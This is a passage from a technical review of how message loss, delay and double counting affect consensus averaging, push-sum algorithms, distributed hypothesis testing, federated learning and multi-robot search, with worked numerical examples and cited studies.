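is the weight that the agent gives its own number in an average round. Take three agents in a line, so that the middle one has two neighbours and the others have one. With perfect delivery the weights are 29, 43 and 29 percent (rounded), so plain averaging favours the middle agent even when nothing gets lost. At a delivery rate of 0.5 on every link they are 31, 37.5 and 31 percent, and as the rate approaches zero all three become equal. Here the losses reduce the bias while making individual runs more random.

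A designer who knows the delivery rates can cancel the bias by rescaling the starting values, as Preciado and colleagues suggest. For the drone and the robot, this means multiplying the drone's value by 2/3 and the robot's by 2. The agreed number then has the right mean, but it can fall outside the range of the original readings. If both agents start at 20 degrees, ordinary averaging always leaves them there. After rescaling, they start at 13.3 and 40 degrees and agree on a random number between them, with a standard deviation of about 5 degrees.

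The same paper bounds the variance on such networks by the product of three factors: one for the starting values, one for the agents' delivery rates and neighbours, and one for the shape of the network. The bound shows what affects the variance but can be far too loose for forecasting. For the two agents with p = 0.5, the bound is 8, but the true variance is 0.05, and no random number between 0 and 1 can have a variance above 0.25.

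### The distribution that nobody has in general

A designer cannot tell from the mean and variance how probable each conclusion is. In both papers, Preciado and colleagues called the full distribution for general one-way networks an open problem. Even the case of two agents shows why a simple formula is unlikely. At p = 0.5, the consensus value falls on separate points such as 1/2 and 1/4. When messages are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the distribution is uniform. When they are very rare but reach A three times as often as B, each arrival narrows the remaining range to its upper half with probability 3/4 and to its lower half with probability 1/4. No single value has a positive probability in that case, but the distribution has no density either, and a histogram of it becomes more jagged as the bars get narrower.

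Mathematicians call such a distribution continuous singular. Nakassis and Mukherjea (2002) gave conditions under which products of random weight matrices lead to one. McKinlay (2012), in *A characterisation of transient random walks on stochastic matrices*, identified exactly when the shares follow a Dirichlet distribution, a standard family for random shares that add up to 1. Of the three cases, only the uniform one belongs to this family. Later work, including 2022 papers by Berenbrink and colleagues and by Elboim and colleagues, has solved more special cases and improved the variance results, but it has not produced a general formula.

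This gap matters less in practice. Because the shares do not depend on the starting values, a designer who knows the delivery rates can simulate the shares many times and reuse the results for any set of observations. Chebyshev's inequality also guarantees that the probability of missing the mean by more than t is at most the variance divided by t². For ten agents at p = 0.5, the conclusion differs from the average of the starting values by more than half their standard deviation at most 4.4 percent of the time.

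### Restoring the exact average

A different algorithm can remove the randomness. In push-sum, which Kempe, Dobra and Gehrke introduced in 2003, each agent holds a value, which starts as its observation, and a weight, which starts at 1. To send a message, an agent splits both into equal parts, keeps one part and sends one to each receiver. The receivers add what they get to their own values and weights. An agent's estimate is its value divided by its weight. Splitting and adding never change the group's totals, even on one-way links, so the estimates converge to the total value divided by the total weight, which is the average observation.

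This works only if every message arrives. Suppose A starts with value 0 and B with value 1, both with weight 1. B keeps half of its value and weight and sends the other half, but the message is lost. The group now has a total value of 0.5 and a total weight of 1.5, so even if every later message arrives, the agents will agree on 1/3 instead of 1/2. In ordinary averaging, a lost message only leaves the receiver unchanged, but here the sender has already reduced its own value and weight.

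Gerencsér and Hendrickx (2015), in *Push sum with transmission failures*, proved that push-sum agents still agree when messages are lost at random, but on a random value within the range of their observations. They describe its distribution only implicitly, as the one that a further step of the algorithm leaves unchanged. For two agents starting at 0 and 1, with one message at a time and 10 percent of messages lost, the paper's bounds put the variance of the agreed value between about 0.0016 and 0.027, and its simulations lie close to the lower end. Ordinary averaging with one message at a time has a variance of 0.083 at any loss rate that is the same in both directions, so push-sum is the better choice here even without a repair. In simulations with five agents, where they tuned both methods to the same accuracy, push-sum was also faster unless nearly all messages were lost and the required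 error was small.

The repair, due to Hadjicostis and colleagues, is to send running totals. A synchronised version appears in *On the Convergence Rate of Average Consensus and Distributed Optimization* (2016). In each round, every agent does the following:

1. It divides its value and weight by the number of its receivers plus one, and keeps one part.
2. It adds one part to a running total of everything it has tried to send to each receiver since the start.
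3. It broadcasts the running totals for value and weight.
4. For each sender it hears from, it subtracts the last total it received from that sender from the new one, and adds the difference to its own value and weight.
5. It divides its value by its weight to get its estimate.

Suppose B's first message gets lost and its second arrives, while A sends nothing. Each cell below gives a value and then a weight.

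| Event | A holds | B holds | Still owed to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| B's first message gets lost | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| B's second message arrives | 0.75, 1.75 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The second message carries the totals for value and weight, which are 0.75 each. A has received nothing from B yet, so it adds the full totals, and B doesn't need to know that its first message failed. Every row adds up to a value of 1 and a weight of 2, so the average the agents are heading for remains 1/2.

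Spiridonoff, Olshevsky and Paschalidis (2018), in *Robust Asynchronous Stochastic Gradient-Push*, add timestamps so that agents can work at different speeds and ignore totals older than the latest they have. Their proof treats each link as an imaginary agent that holds whatever is lost or late until a later message delivers it. With these extra agents included, nothing ever disappears, and the method becomes ordinary push-sum on a larger network. They proved that every agent's estimate converges exponentially to the exact average of the starting values, under these assumptions:

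- A route of working links leads from every agent to every other.
- Delays have an upper limit.
- Every agent wakes up and takes part at least once in some fixed number of rounds.
- No link fails more than some fixed number of times in a row.

Each agent must also know how many receivers it has. Gerencsér and Hendrickx point out that the repair requires agents to tell their neighbours apart and store extra numbers for every link.

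This guarantees that the conclusion does not depend on which messages arrive, and all the remaining uncertainty comes from the observations. The designer can also choose the influence weights. If one thermometer should have twice the influence of the others, its agent can start with twice the value and twice the weight.

The agents are guaranteed to converge eventually, but the proven bound on their speed is very loose. Even for two agents with no failures and the shortest delays, it guarantees only that the error shrinks by a factor of 2.7 every 67 million rounds. Spiridonoff and colleagues report much faster convergence in simulations. If the mission ends early, the estimates will omit any values not yet delivered over the links.

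Purely random losses also violate the limit on consecutive failures, since a run of failures of any length will eventually occur. This matters little over a short mission. If a link loses 30 percent of its messages, the chance of ten consecutive losses in 200 rounds is at most about 0.1 percent. *Convergence Rate Analysis of Ratio Consensus Algorithms with Column-Allowable Matrices* (2026) directly studies the long-term behavior of push-sum with random weight matrices. It shows that, under suitable conditions, disagreement shrinks exponentially at a rate given by the gap between the two leading growth rates of the matrix product.

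The method assumes honest senders, though *Resilient Average Consensus with Adversaries via Distributed Detection and Recovery* (2024) extends running totals to networks with dishonest senders. The method also averages a fixed set of starting values, whereas most agents keep observing while they communicate. Mojica-Nava, Yanguas-Rojas and Uribe (2020) adapt it to that case in *Robust Asynchronous and Network-Independent Cooperative Learning*.

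## Accumulating evidence: when lost messages change the verdict

So far the agents have averaged numbers they observed once, at the start. Two robots that watch a vehicle for ten minutes have hundreds of readings to combine, and new readings keep coming in while they exchange messages. Researchers call this setting social learning. Continuing evidence makes the long-run conclusion more predictable, because the random effects of individual losses average out. But unequal delivery rates can make the group increasingly certain of the hypothesis that fits its data less well.

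### Pooling and updating in every round

In the most common model, each agent does two things per round. It pools its own belief with those it has received by multiplying them, after raising each to the power of a weight. Then it applies Bayes' rule to a new observation s of its own:

μᵢ,new(θ) ∝ ℓᵢ(s | θ) × ∏ⱼ μⱼ(θ)^(aᵢⱼ).

The weights aᵢⱼ that agent i gives to the different agents add up to 1. The rule is simpler on the log-odds scale. If zᵢ is agent i's log odds for hypothesis A against hypothesis B, then

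zᵢ,new = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ zⱼ + log(ℓᵢ(s | A) / ℓᵢ(s | B)).

This is repeated averaging with a little new evidence added in every round, so the influence weights from averaging apply here too.

To forecast where the log odds will go, a designer needs to know how much evidence an average observation provides. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures this. If f(s) is the actual probability of observation s, the divergence of hypothesis θ from reality is

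D(θ) = Σₛ f(s) log(f(s) / ℓ(s | θ)).

The divergence of θ is zero if θ gives every observation its correct probability, and positive otherwise. For a sensor that reports the right one of two answers 75 percent of the time, the divergence of the wrong answer is 0.75 × log 3 + 0.25 × log(1/3) = 0.55 in natural logarithms. Each reading therefore multiplies the odds of the right answer by a geometric average of e^0.55, or about 1.7.

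If one hypothesis is correct for every agent, its divergence is zero for all of them, and no agent's evidence favours another in the long run. Lost messages then affect the speed of learning but not its result. Parasnis, Franceschetti and Touri (2020), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning on Random Digraphs with Aperiodically Varying Network Connectivity*, proved this for agents that average the probabilities themselves. With probability 1, all agents learn the truth over randomly failing links, even if the network is poorly connected for arbitrarily long periods. The main conditions are that periods of good connection keep recurring, that every agent keeps some minimum influence, and that the agents' combined data can identify the truth.

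Oukaci, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides (2026), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Heterogeneous and Time-Varying Aggregation Rules*, proved that, under certain conditions, agents on a fixed network can learn the truth even if they use different pooling rules and change them over time. Whatever rules they use, how fast they can learn is limited by how informative their observations are. A single uninformed agent can slow the whole network's learning to less than exponential speed.

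Often, however, no hypothesis on the list is exactly right. In *Fast Convergence Rates for Distributed Non-Bayesian Learning*, Nedić, Olshevsky and Uribe (2015) study agents that look for the hypothesis with the smallest total divergence, F(θ) = D₁(θ) + D₂(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ). In their example, two agents take noisy readings that average 1 and 2. None of the three hypotheses predicts both averages correctly. The divergences are as follows:

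| Hypothesis | Predicted averages | Agent 1's divergence | Agent 2's divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.125 | 2 | 2.125 |
| θ₂ | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| θ₃ | 0 and 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

Agent 1 can't choose between θ₁ and θ₂ on its own, and agent 2 can't choose between θ₂ and θ₃. Together they settle on θ₂.

### A learning rate that does not depend on the network

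Mojica-Nava and colleagues combine this kind of learning with push-sum and running totals. An agent's value is now its log odds multiplied by its weight, and in every round the agent adds the log-likelihood ratio of its latest observation to this value.

They proved that, with probability 1, every agent's belief in every wrong hypothesis decays exponentially. "Wrong" here means any hypothesis that does not have the smallest total divergence. In the long run, the log odds of a wrong hypothesis against the best one, θ*, fall per round by at least

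(F(θ′) − F(θ*)) / n,

where θ′ is the second-best hypothesis. Neither the network's shape nor its loss rate appears in this formula. Because running totals keep anything from getting lost for good, the values add up to all the evidence so far and the weights to n. Each agent's log odds therefore approach the total evidence divided by n.

The simulations used four agents connected in a path, a star or a cycle. Alone, agents 1 and 4 would each have chosen the first of three hypotheses and agent 2 the second, but the third had the smallest total divergence. With 20 percent of messages lost and agents awake 90 percent of the time, the beliefs swung between hypotheses for a while and then settled on the third. Settling took longer when agents were awake only half the time.

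The theorem predicts which hypothesis the agents will settle on, but not how often they will be wrong before then. Scala, Carpentiero and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of Social Learning*, warn against treating a fast decay of belief in wrong hypotheses as a sign of accuracy. If every agent squares its beliefs and rescales them, belief in wrong hypotheses decays twice as fast, but each agent favours the same hypothesis as it would have otherwise, so it makes exactly as many mistakes.

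### What happens when an assumption fails

The theorem requires the network conditions listed earlier for running totals, including working routes between all agents and a limit on delays. It also requires each agent's messages to arrive in the order they were sent, a condition that is easy to meet because the messages carry timestamps.

Without an upper limit on delays, an agent can't tell a slow neighbour from one that has crashed. Su and Vaidya (2018), in *Asynchronous Distributed Hypothesis Testing in the Presence of Crash Failures*, let delays be arbitrarily long but finite, and let up to f agents crash. Each agent waits for messages from all but f of its neighbours and continues without the rest. This works only if the group can do without some of its evidence. Suppose four agents can all hear one another and f = 1. Agent 4 might always be the slowest, so the other three never use its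 messages. If only agent 4 can distinguish A from B, those three will never learn which is true. Su and Vaidya's condition for this network is that any three agents must be able to identify the truth together.

The theorem also assumes that no hypothesis in any agent's model gives a possible observation a probability of zero. If one did and the observation occurred, the agent's belief in that hypothesis would drop to zero. Because the agents multiply their beliefs together, this zero would spread to the whole group, and no later evidence could undo it. A single faulty reading could then permanently rule out the true hypothesis.

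Finally, the observations must come from a world that stays the same. If a group gains 0.05 in log odds for A per round, it reaches +5 after 100 rounds. If the truth then switches to B and the evidence changes to −0.05 per round, the group needs another 100 rounds to return to even odds.

### Two agents cut off from each other

A permanent split does the most damage, and its effect depends on the pooling rule. Suppose agent 1 has a camera and agent 2 a microphone, and they must decide whether a vehicle is a tank (A) or a personnel carrier (B). The vehicle is a tank with a carrier's engine, so it looks like a tank but sounds like a carrier. Agent 1's readings favour A by an average of 0.3 per round, and agent 2's favour B by 0.2. The total divergence is 0.2 for A and 0.3 for B, so A fits the combined data better.

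If the agents use plain weighted pooling, each averages its log odds with the other's when a message arrives and keeps its own when none does. After a permanent split, each learns only from its own sensor. After 20 rounds, agent 1's log odds average +6, or about 400 to 1 for A, and agent 2's average −4, or about 55 to 1 for B. The agents reach opposite conclusions, and each becomes more confident over time.

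A single message can change what happens if the link is later restored. If both agents' first messages arrive, both move to +1 and lean towards A. If only agent 2's message arrives, agent 1 drops to +1 while agent 2 stays at −4, so their average falls to −1.5. Later evidence can reverse this shift, but it may take dozens of rounds.

Push-sum does worse than plain pooling while the split lasts. In every round, each agent sets aside half its value and half its weight for a neighbour that never receives them. After 20 rounds its weight is about one millionth. The agent also halves its older evidence each round but adds each new reading at full strength, so its verdict depends almost entirely on its last few readings. Dividing by the tiny weight also makes it far too confident. If the sensors have Gaussian noise, agent 1 will conclude A about 75 percent of the time and B the rest of the time,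 however long it watches, whereas with plain pooling it would have settled on A.

If the link comes back, the running totals deliver all the missing evidence at once, which solves the problem. If it doesn't, the agents have to notice the split and stop setting evidence aside. This is difficult on one-way links, because a neighbour that sends nothing may still be receiving messages.

### When the verdict flips

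The vehicle example also shows how the network can change the verdict without any split. Let d₁ be the delivery rate of agent 1's messages and d₂ that of agent 2's. Under plain pooling, an agent's influence weight is proportional to how often its messages arrive, so the weights are d₁/(d₁ + d₂) and d₂/(d₁ + d₂). In each round, the group's log odds for A change on average by

0.3 × d₁/(d₁ + d₂) − 0.2 × d₂/(d₁ + d₂) = (0.3d₁ − 0.2d₂) / (d₁ + d₂).

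This is positive if d₁/d₂ is above 2/3 and negative if below. So if all of agent 2's messages arrive, the group concludes B when fewer than two-thirds of agent 1's messages get through.

| Agent 1's delivery rate | Influence weights of agents 1 and 2 | Change in log odds per round | Long-run verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% and 50% | +0.050 | A |
| 0.8 | 44% and 56% | +0.022 | A |
| 2/3 | 40% and 60% | 0 | None |
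| 0.5 | 33% and 67% | −0.033 | B |
| 0.2 | 17% and 83% | −0.117 | B |

In the previous section, random message losses made the agents' conclusion random. Here the losses still randomize how much each reading counts toward the result, but over thousands of readings these shares average out to the influence weights. A designer who knows the delivery rates and the sensors' average evidence can therefore predict the long-run verdict with certainty, except exactly at the threshold.

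Over a shorter mission, the agents may reach either verdict. With Gaussian sensors and perfect delivery, they choose A about 92 percent of the time after 200 rounds. If half of agent 1's messages are lost, they choose B, the worse verdict, about 80 percent of the time after 200 rounds and about 97 percent after 1,000, so more observation makes the worse verdict more likely. At a delivery rate of 0.7, just above the threshold, they choose A less than 60 percent of the time after 200 rounds, although they settle on A in the long run.

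Designers who don't know the exact delivery rates can also use the threshold as a bound. If both links deliver more than two-thirds of their messages, d₁/d₂ must be above 2/3, and the group will settle on A. Even heavy losses don't change the long-run verdict if they are equal in both directions. A larger group settles on the hypothesis with the smallest average divergence, with each agent weighted by its influence. If every agent's own data favour A, the group settles on A whatever the weights are.

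The label given to the converted tank may not matter much, because neither hypothesis is quite true of it. The same numbers could also describe a real tank and a badly calibrated microphone. The group would then conclude something false because the network had given the faulty sensor more influence.

Push-sum with running totals avoids the flip. In each round the agents add 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 to the total value, and the total weight stays at 2. So in the long run each agent's log odds for A rise by 0.05 per round at any delivery rate, as long as messages keep getting through in both directions.

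This protects the group from lost messages but not from missing observations. In the algorithm of Mojica-Nava and colleagues, agents take readings only when they are awake, but in the proof every agent takes one reading per round. Nedić and colleagues allow for missing readings by multiplying each agent's divergence by how often it observes. If agent 1 takes a reading in only half the rounds, it contributes 0.15 per round, less than agent 2's 0.2, so the group concludes B even though no evidence is lost in transit.

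### The same bias in federated learning

In federated learning, devices that take part more often pull the shared model towards their own data. *Resilience Beyond Stationary Client Unavailability* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two devices and a model that is a single number. The best value is 0 for one device's data and 100 for the other's, so the best compromise is 50.

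Let the devices be available in each round with probabilities p₁ and p₂. If both take part, the model moves towards 50, and if only one does, it moves towards that device's own best value. Averaging over these cases, the expected long-run value is

100 × p₂(1 − p₁/2) / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂).

For p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.3, this is about 18. Training for longer does not bring it any closer to 50.

*FedeRage* (2026) shows the same problem with five devices, three of which take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. If the server averages the updates it receives equally, the two rarer devices together get about 9 percent of the influence instead of 40 percent. This matters most when their data differ from the others'.

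Availability that varies over time may cause further harm. Xiang and colleagues trained an image classifier with 100 devices whose availability rose and fell together in a 20-round cycle. When they made the swings larger, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. However, under their formula, the change also lowered average availability from 9 to 5 percent, so the swings may not explain the whole drop.

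In the proposed method, FedSWE, a returning device compensates for the rounds it missed, and the server smooths its updates over time. The method doesn't require information about how often each device is available. It provably converges to a stationary point (where small changes bring no first-order improvement) of the objective that weights all devices equally, assuming that devices drop out independently and that each one's average availability over some fixed number of rounds stays above a minimum. Like running totals, FedSWE removes the bias by making up for what was missing, so it can't help with a device that never returns.

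### The lasting cost of distance

Even if every message arrives, information needs time to cross a network. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (Carpentiero, Scala and colleagues, 2026) compares the best decision one agent in a network can make with the best decision of a central computer that receives every observation immediately. Each message takes one round to reach a neighbour, who can use it in that same round. If agent j's data must make d + 1 hops to reach agent k, their distance dⱼₖ is d, and agent k is missing agent j's d latest observations.

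For two equally likely hypotheses and identical Gaussian sensors, each providing average evidence Δ per reading, they found that the error probability of agent k is eventually larger than the central computer's by a factor of

exp((Δ/4) × Σⱼ dⱼₖ).

With N observations, the error probability shrinks roughly as exp(−NΔ/4), so each missing observation multiplies it by exp(Δ/4). The number missing stays the same over time, so the ratio between the error probabilities with and without the missing observations never returns to 1, although both probabilities approach zero.

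In a ring of 25 agents where each hears only the one before it and Δ = 0.05, each agent is missing 1 + 2 + … + 23 = 276 observations. Its error probability is therefore eventually exp(0.0125 × 276), or about 31, times the central computer's. After 40 rounds, the error probability is about 10 in a million for each agent and 0.3 in a million for the central computer. The 25 agents together gather 276 observations in about 11 rounds, so each agent is always about 11 rounds behind. Waiting doesn't close this gap, because the central computer keeps learning too.

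Lost messages lengthen these distances. If every link in the ring loses half its messages, and agents keep forwarding everything they have, a hop takes two rounds on average instead of one. Each agent then lacks 576 observations on average, and its error probability is more than 1,300 times the central computer's.

A better network layout can greatly shorten the delay. In a ring of 50 agents with perfect delivery, the delay is 23.5 rounds. In a random network of the same size with about four links per agent, it is fewer than two rounds, according to an approximation by Carpentiero and colleagues. Their limit applies to agents that forward labelled evidence from every agent they hear from. Plain weighted pooling loses more, because the agents overwrite their beliefs and can no longer tell which evidence they have already used.

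### When agents see only each other's decisions

Agents that send only their current decision learn much more slowly, even over perfect links. In *The Social Learning Barrier* (Brandl, 2025), each agent gets a private signal in every round, sees what its neighbours chose in the previous round, and makes its own choice. The probability of a wrong choice after t rounds shrinks roughly as exp(−rt), and Brandl uses the rate r to measure how fast agents learn.

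With two possible answers and signals that are right 75 percent of the time, an agent on its own learns at a rate of 0.144. If n agents share their signals, each learns n times as fast. But if they see only each other's choices, the slowest agent's rate is at most 0.549, regardless of the number of agents, their network, or their strategies. This limit is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of a single agent's signal, the same 0.55 as in the earlier sensor example. Four agents who share their signals learn at a rate of 0.576, which is faster than the slowest agent in a group of any size that shares only choices.

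The limit exists because each choice has to serve two purposes. An agent should choose the answer most likely to be right, but its choice gives the others new information only if it depends on the agent's own signals. Suppose all the agents were wrong extremely rarely. If A is true and everyone is choosing A, an agent must almost never switch to B, even when its own signals point to B. But agents this reluctant to switch will behave much the same way when B is true. If an unlucky start has led them all to A, there is a positive probability that none of them ever switches and they never learn the truth.

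Large groups can get close to the limit if each agent follows its own signals when they are decisive and otherwise copies the previous round's majority. Some agents can exceed the limit if others do worse. In one of Brandl's examples, half the agents always choose whatever their latest signal indicates, so they never learn, but the other half can read those signals and learn at a rate that grows with the size of the group. Losing messages can't raise the limit, because agents with perfect links could ignore some messages at random.

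The barrier disappears if agents have two equally good ways to express each answer. They can then choose the best answer and reveal their latest signal by which of its two versions they use. For signals with only two values, one extra bit per message is enough, and in a group where everyone sees everyone else, the learning rate again grows in proportion to the number of agents.

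## Evidence counted twice or altered on the way

Adding log odds gives the right total only if each observation is counted once. Suppose a scout gets a reading that adds 1 to the natural log odds that the target is in the north, and sends it to two relay robots, which both forward it to a ground robot. If the ground robot starts at even odds and counts the reading once, it reaches odds of 2.7 to 1, or 73 percent. If it takes the two copies for separate readings, it adds 2 and reaches odds of 7.4 to 1, or 88 percent. Treating one observation received by several routes as several independent observations is called double counting. *Interactive Sensing and Decision Making in Social Networks* (2014) uses the sensor-network term "data incest" and traces the problem to loops in the network, which give one agent's information two distinct paths to the same receiver.

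Lost messages make the size of the error random. If each route delivers 70 percent of messages, independently of the other, the reading arrives twice in 49 percent of runs, once in 42 percent and never in 9 percent. The ground robot's belief ends up at 88, 73 or 50 percent respectively. Only 73 percent is right, so losing the message on just one route corrects the robot's belief.

Two agents that keep exchanging beliefs can double count evidence without any relay. Suppose two robots each estimate a landmark's position with a standard deviation of 1 metre. For independent estimates, the precisions (1 divided by the variance) add. If each robot adds the other's precision to its own at every exchange, both precisions double each time. After ten exchanges, the robots claim a standard deviation of about 3 centimetres, though neither has looked at the landmark again.

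An agent that knows the network can sometimes subtract what it has counted twice. *Interactive Sensing in Social Networks* (2013) gives an example with five agents. Agents 1 and 2 send their evidence to agents 3 and 4, which each add an observation of their own and pass the sum to agent 5. If every observation is worth 1, agent 5 receives two sums of 3, and the total of 6 includes the observations of agents 1 and 2 twice. Agent 5 also hears from agents 1 and 2 directly, so it can subtract 1 for each and get the correct total of 4. Without the link from agent 2, agent 5 can't correct the total exactly. It can subtract only agent 1's evidence and get 5, or ignore one of the two sums and get 3. Losing one message on that link has the same effect, so a loss can cause double counting as well as hide it.

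### A gap or a duplicate

A sender that cannot confirm delivery must risk either leaving a gap in the receiver's evidence or duplicating some of it. Suppose a link delivers 70 percent of messages in each direction, and a robot gets no acknowledgement after sending a reading. Either the reading got lost, which happens in 30 percent of attempts, or it arrived and the acknowledgement got lost, which happens in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21 percent. So when no acknowledgement comes, the probability that the reading arrived is 21/51, or 41 percent. If the robot doesn't resend the reading, the receiver lacks it 59 percent of the time. If the robot resends it once and the receiver cannot recognise a copy, the receiver counts the reading twice 29 percent of the time and still lacks it 18 percent of the time.

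Acknowledging the acknowledgements doesn't solve the problem, because whoever sends the last message never learns whether it arrived. Making duplicates harmless is easier. If messages have serial numbers, the receiver can discard second copies, so the sender can repeat a message any number of times. The running totals used with push-sum also make duplicates harmless, because a repeated total adds nothing. But a serial number identifies only the message, not the observations in it. When a relay forwards the sum of several observations, the receiver can recognise them only if they still carry their own labels, which is how the merge rules in the next section work.

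### Pooling when nobody knows what is shared

Agents that can't keep labels can instead pool their estimates as if these might share all their evidence. Covariance intersection, which Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997, does this for estimates with Gaussian errors. For two estimates x₁ and x₂ of a single number, with variances v₁ and v₂, the pooled variance v and estimate x are

1/v = w/v₁ + (1 − w)/v₂ and x = v × (w x₁/v₁ + (1 − w) x₂/v₂).

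The agent chooses the weight w, between 0 and 1, that makes v as small as possible. If the errors were independent, the agent could add the precisions without either weight. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, warns that errors in groups of agents are routinely not independent.

Suppose both estimates have a variance of 1. An agent that assumes their errors are independent will calculate a variance of 0.5 for their average. The true variance is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the errors, so it is 0.5 for independent errors and 1 for two copies of the same estimate. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1 for any w, which is never too low. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) states the guarantee: if neither input's stated accuracy is higher than its true accuracy, the same holds for the result, whatever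 the correlation between the inputs. An estimate from a robot that has already double counted doesn't meet this condition, and covariance intersection cannot correct it.

The drawback of covariance intersection is that agreement never increases confidence. Ten independent sensors, each with a variance of 1, could together give a variance of 0.1, but covariance intersection still gives 1. *State Estimation* (2026) calls the method pessimistic because it treats all data as fully correlated and cannot make use of independent information. *On the Arithmetic and Geometric Fusion of Beliefs for Distributed Inference* (Kayaalp, İnan and colleagues, 2022) notes that the method is related to multiplying weighted beliefs, the pooling rule of the previous section. Two agents at +1 in log odds who pool that way with weights of one half stay at +1, or 73 percent, even when their readings were independent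 and should together give 88 percent.

Pooling still helps when the estimates are accurate about different things. Suppose one robot locates a landmark with a variance of 1 east to west and 4 north to south, and another robot has those variances reversed. With w = 1/2, the pooled variance is 1.6 in both directions. Each robot's variance rises from 1 to 1.6 in its more accurate direction but falls from 4 to 1.6 in the other. If the errors were in fact independent, the pooled variance could have been 0.8 in both directions.

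The loss is worst where only one robot has looked. *Multi-robot Learning-based Informative Path Planning Using Spatio-Temporal Gaussian Process Kalman Filter* (2026) uses covariance intersection, with one weight for the whole map, for robots that meet only occasionally. It notes that this reduces a sender's influence in cells that only the sender has observed. For example, if one robot has raised a cell's precision from 1 to 5 and pools with a robot that has never been there, with w = 1/2, the pooled precision is 3. If the first robot adopts the pooled map, it becomes less certain about that cell. *CONSORT* (2026), a planner for robots without GPS, also accepts this loss, because its robots exchange position estimates with a shared history and adding the information directly would count that history twice.

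A fusion method can justify a more confident combined estimate when more is known about how the original estimates are correlated. According to *Dual Approach to Inverse Covariance Intersection Fusion* (Ajgl and Straka, 2024), the theory for completely unknown correlations is mature, while the case of partial knowledge, such as knowing that the estimates share some information or noise, is still being actively researched.

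### Four robots that repeat themselves

The simulation by Farr and colleagues shows how repeated pooling can affect a whole team by comparing four protocols for the four-robot search. Depending on the protocol, each robot sends nothing, its most probable cell at every step, its five most probable cells at every step, or its five most probable cells only when it has new information, defined as a change of at least 0.20 in its entropy.

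They combined these with base loss rates of 0, 10 and 30 percent, delays of 0, 1 and 3 steps, and three definitions of success, in which at least two, three or all four robots had to reach the target within 200 steps. This made 108 conditions, and they ran each 1,000 times. They also counted the runs in which the team failed although its members' beliefs nearly matched, which they call "malignant epistemic herding". With a perfect network and two robots needed for success, the results were as follows:

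| What the robots send | Success | Failure with matching beliefs | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Best cell, every step | 36.1% | 63.9% | 1,895 |
| Five best cells, every step | 64.2% | 35.8% | 1,510 |
| Five best cells, on new information | 71.3% | 1.6% | 20 |

The figures in the third column must be shares of all runs, although the paper's appendix labels them as shares of failed runs. For both protocols that send at every step, these figures and the success rates add up to 100 percent, so every failed run under those protocols ended in agreement. Across all network settings, the beliefs matched in 96 percent of failures with best-cell messages, 99 percent with five-cell messages at every step, and 6 percent when robots sent messages only when they had new information.

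This measure shows only that the robots agreed and the team failed. In the failed runs, though, the robots gave the target's true cell a probability below 0.1 percent, so they had not agreed on the right place. Robots that send five cells at every step agree at the end of nearly every run but are right 64 percent of the time, so an operator cannot tell from their agreement whether they are right.

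Farr and colleagues blame these failures on a feedback loop. A robot that happens to be confident gets more weight, which pulls the others towards its belief and makes them confident too. Their broadcasts then strengthen the belief further. False sightings can't explain the failures, because the robots' sensors never report a target that isn't there.

Under the published pooling rule, for example, a receiver adds the weighted probabilities in the messages to its own and rescales. Suppose the other three robots keep naming the same five cells, with a probability of 2 percent for each cell, and the receiver starts with almost no probability on those cells. In each step, the receiver adds 0.1 to its total for the five cells and then divides everything by 1.1. After one step it gives the five cells 9 percent, close to the senders' 10 percent. After 20 steps it gives them 85 percent, although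 no robot has seen anything new.

To separate loss from delay, we can average the success rates over the three definitions of success:

| What the robots send | Perfect network | 30% base loss | 3-step delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cell, every step | 34.5% | 39.3% | 35.1% | 38.1% |
| Five best cells, every step | 62.9% | 62.7% | 59.6% | 61.1% |
| Five best cells, on new information | 70.1% | 69.4% | 69.3% | 69.8% |

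Each figure comes from 3,000 runs, so differences of up to about 2.5 points could be due to chance. Delay alone lowered results by about 3 points for the robots that send five cells at every step. Message loss alone did no measurable harm, although a base rate of 30 percent means that 76 percent of messages get lost when all four robots send at once. It helped the robots that send only their best cell, probably because fewer of their repeated messages got through.

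Sending messages only when there was new information cut their number by more than 98 percent and raised the success rate. But successful searches took longer, averaging 93 steps instead of 83 when two robots had to arrive. Having fewer messages does not explain the whole gain in success. In a separate test that required three robots to arrive, a threshold of 0.05 reduced the messages per run from 1,605 to 51, but success stayed at about 62 percent. It rose to 70 percent at a threshold of 0.20 and to 76 percent at 0.35. False agreement was rarest at 0.20, where the robots held matching beliefs in 9 percent of failures, compared with 19 percent at 0.35, the threshold with the most successes.

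The advantage also held on larger maps. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, with 500 steps and three robots needed, the team succeeded in 58 percent of runs when robots sent messages upon getting new information and in 45 percent when they sent them at every step.

These robots always walk towards their most probable cell and pool beliefs by a fixed formula. Both rules are hand-written, and the robots never learn better ones. Farr and colleagues suggest that agents trained to succeed at the task would probably learn to suppress the herding, but they did not test this. The formula weights beliefs by certainty, an idea taken from covariance intersection, whose guarantee does not extend to probabilities over map cells. The results show how far repetition can mislead a team under this formula, but another pooling rule could give quite different rates.

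### Messages that change from relay to relay

So far every message that arrived was accurate. Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, study messages that relays may drop or alter. The question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. A source makes an observation, and the message reaches the receiver after T noisy steps, with the source's own observation as the first. At each step:

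- The message gets through with probability p.
- If it gets through, a 0 turns into a 1 with probability μ₀₁, and a 1 turns into a 0 with probability μ₁₀.

Both mutation rates are below one half. The receiver hears from n sources through independent chains, knows how long the chains are, and applies Bayes' rule without error.

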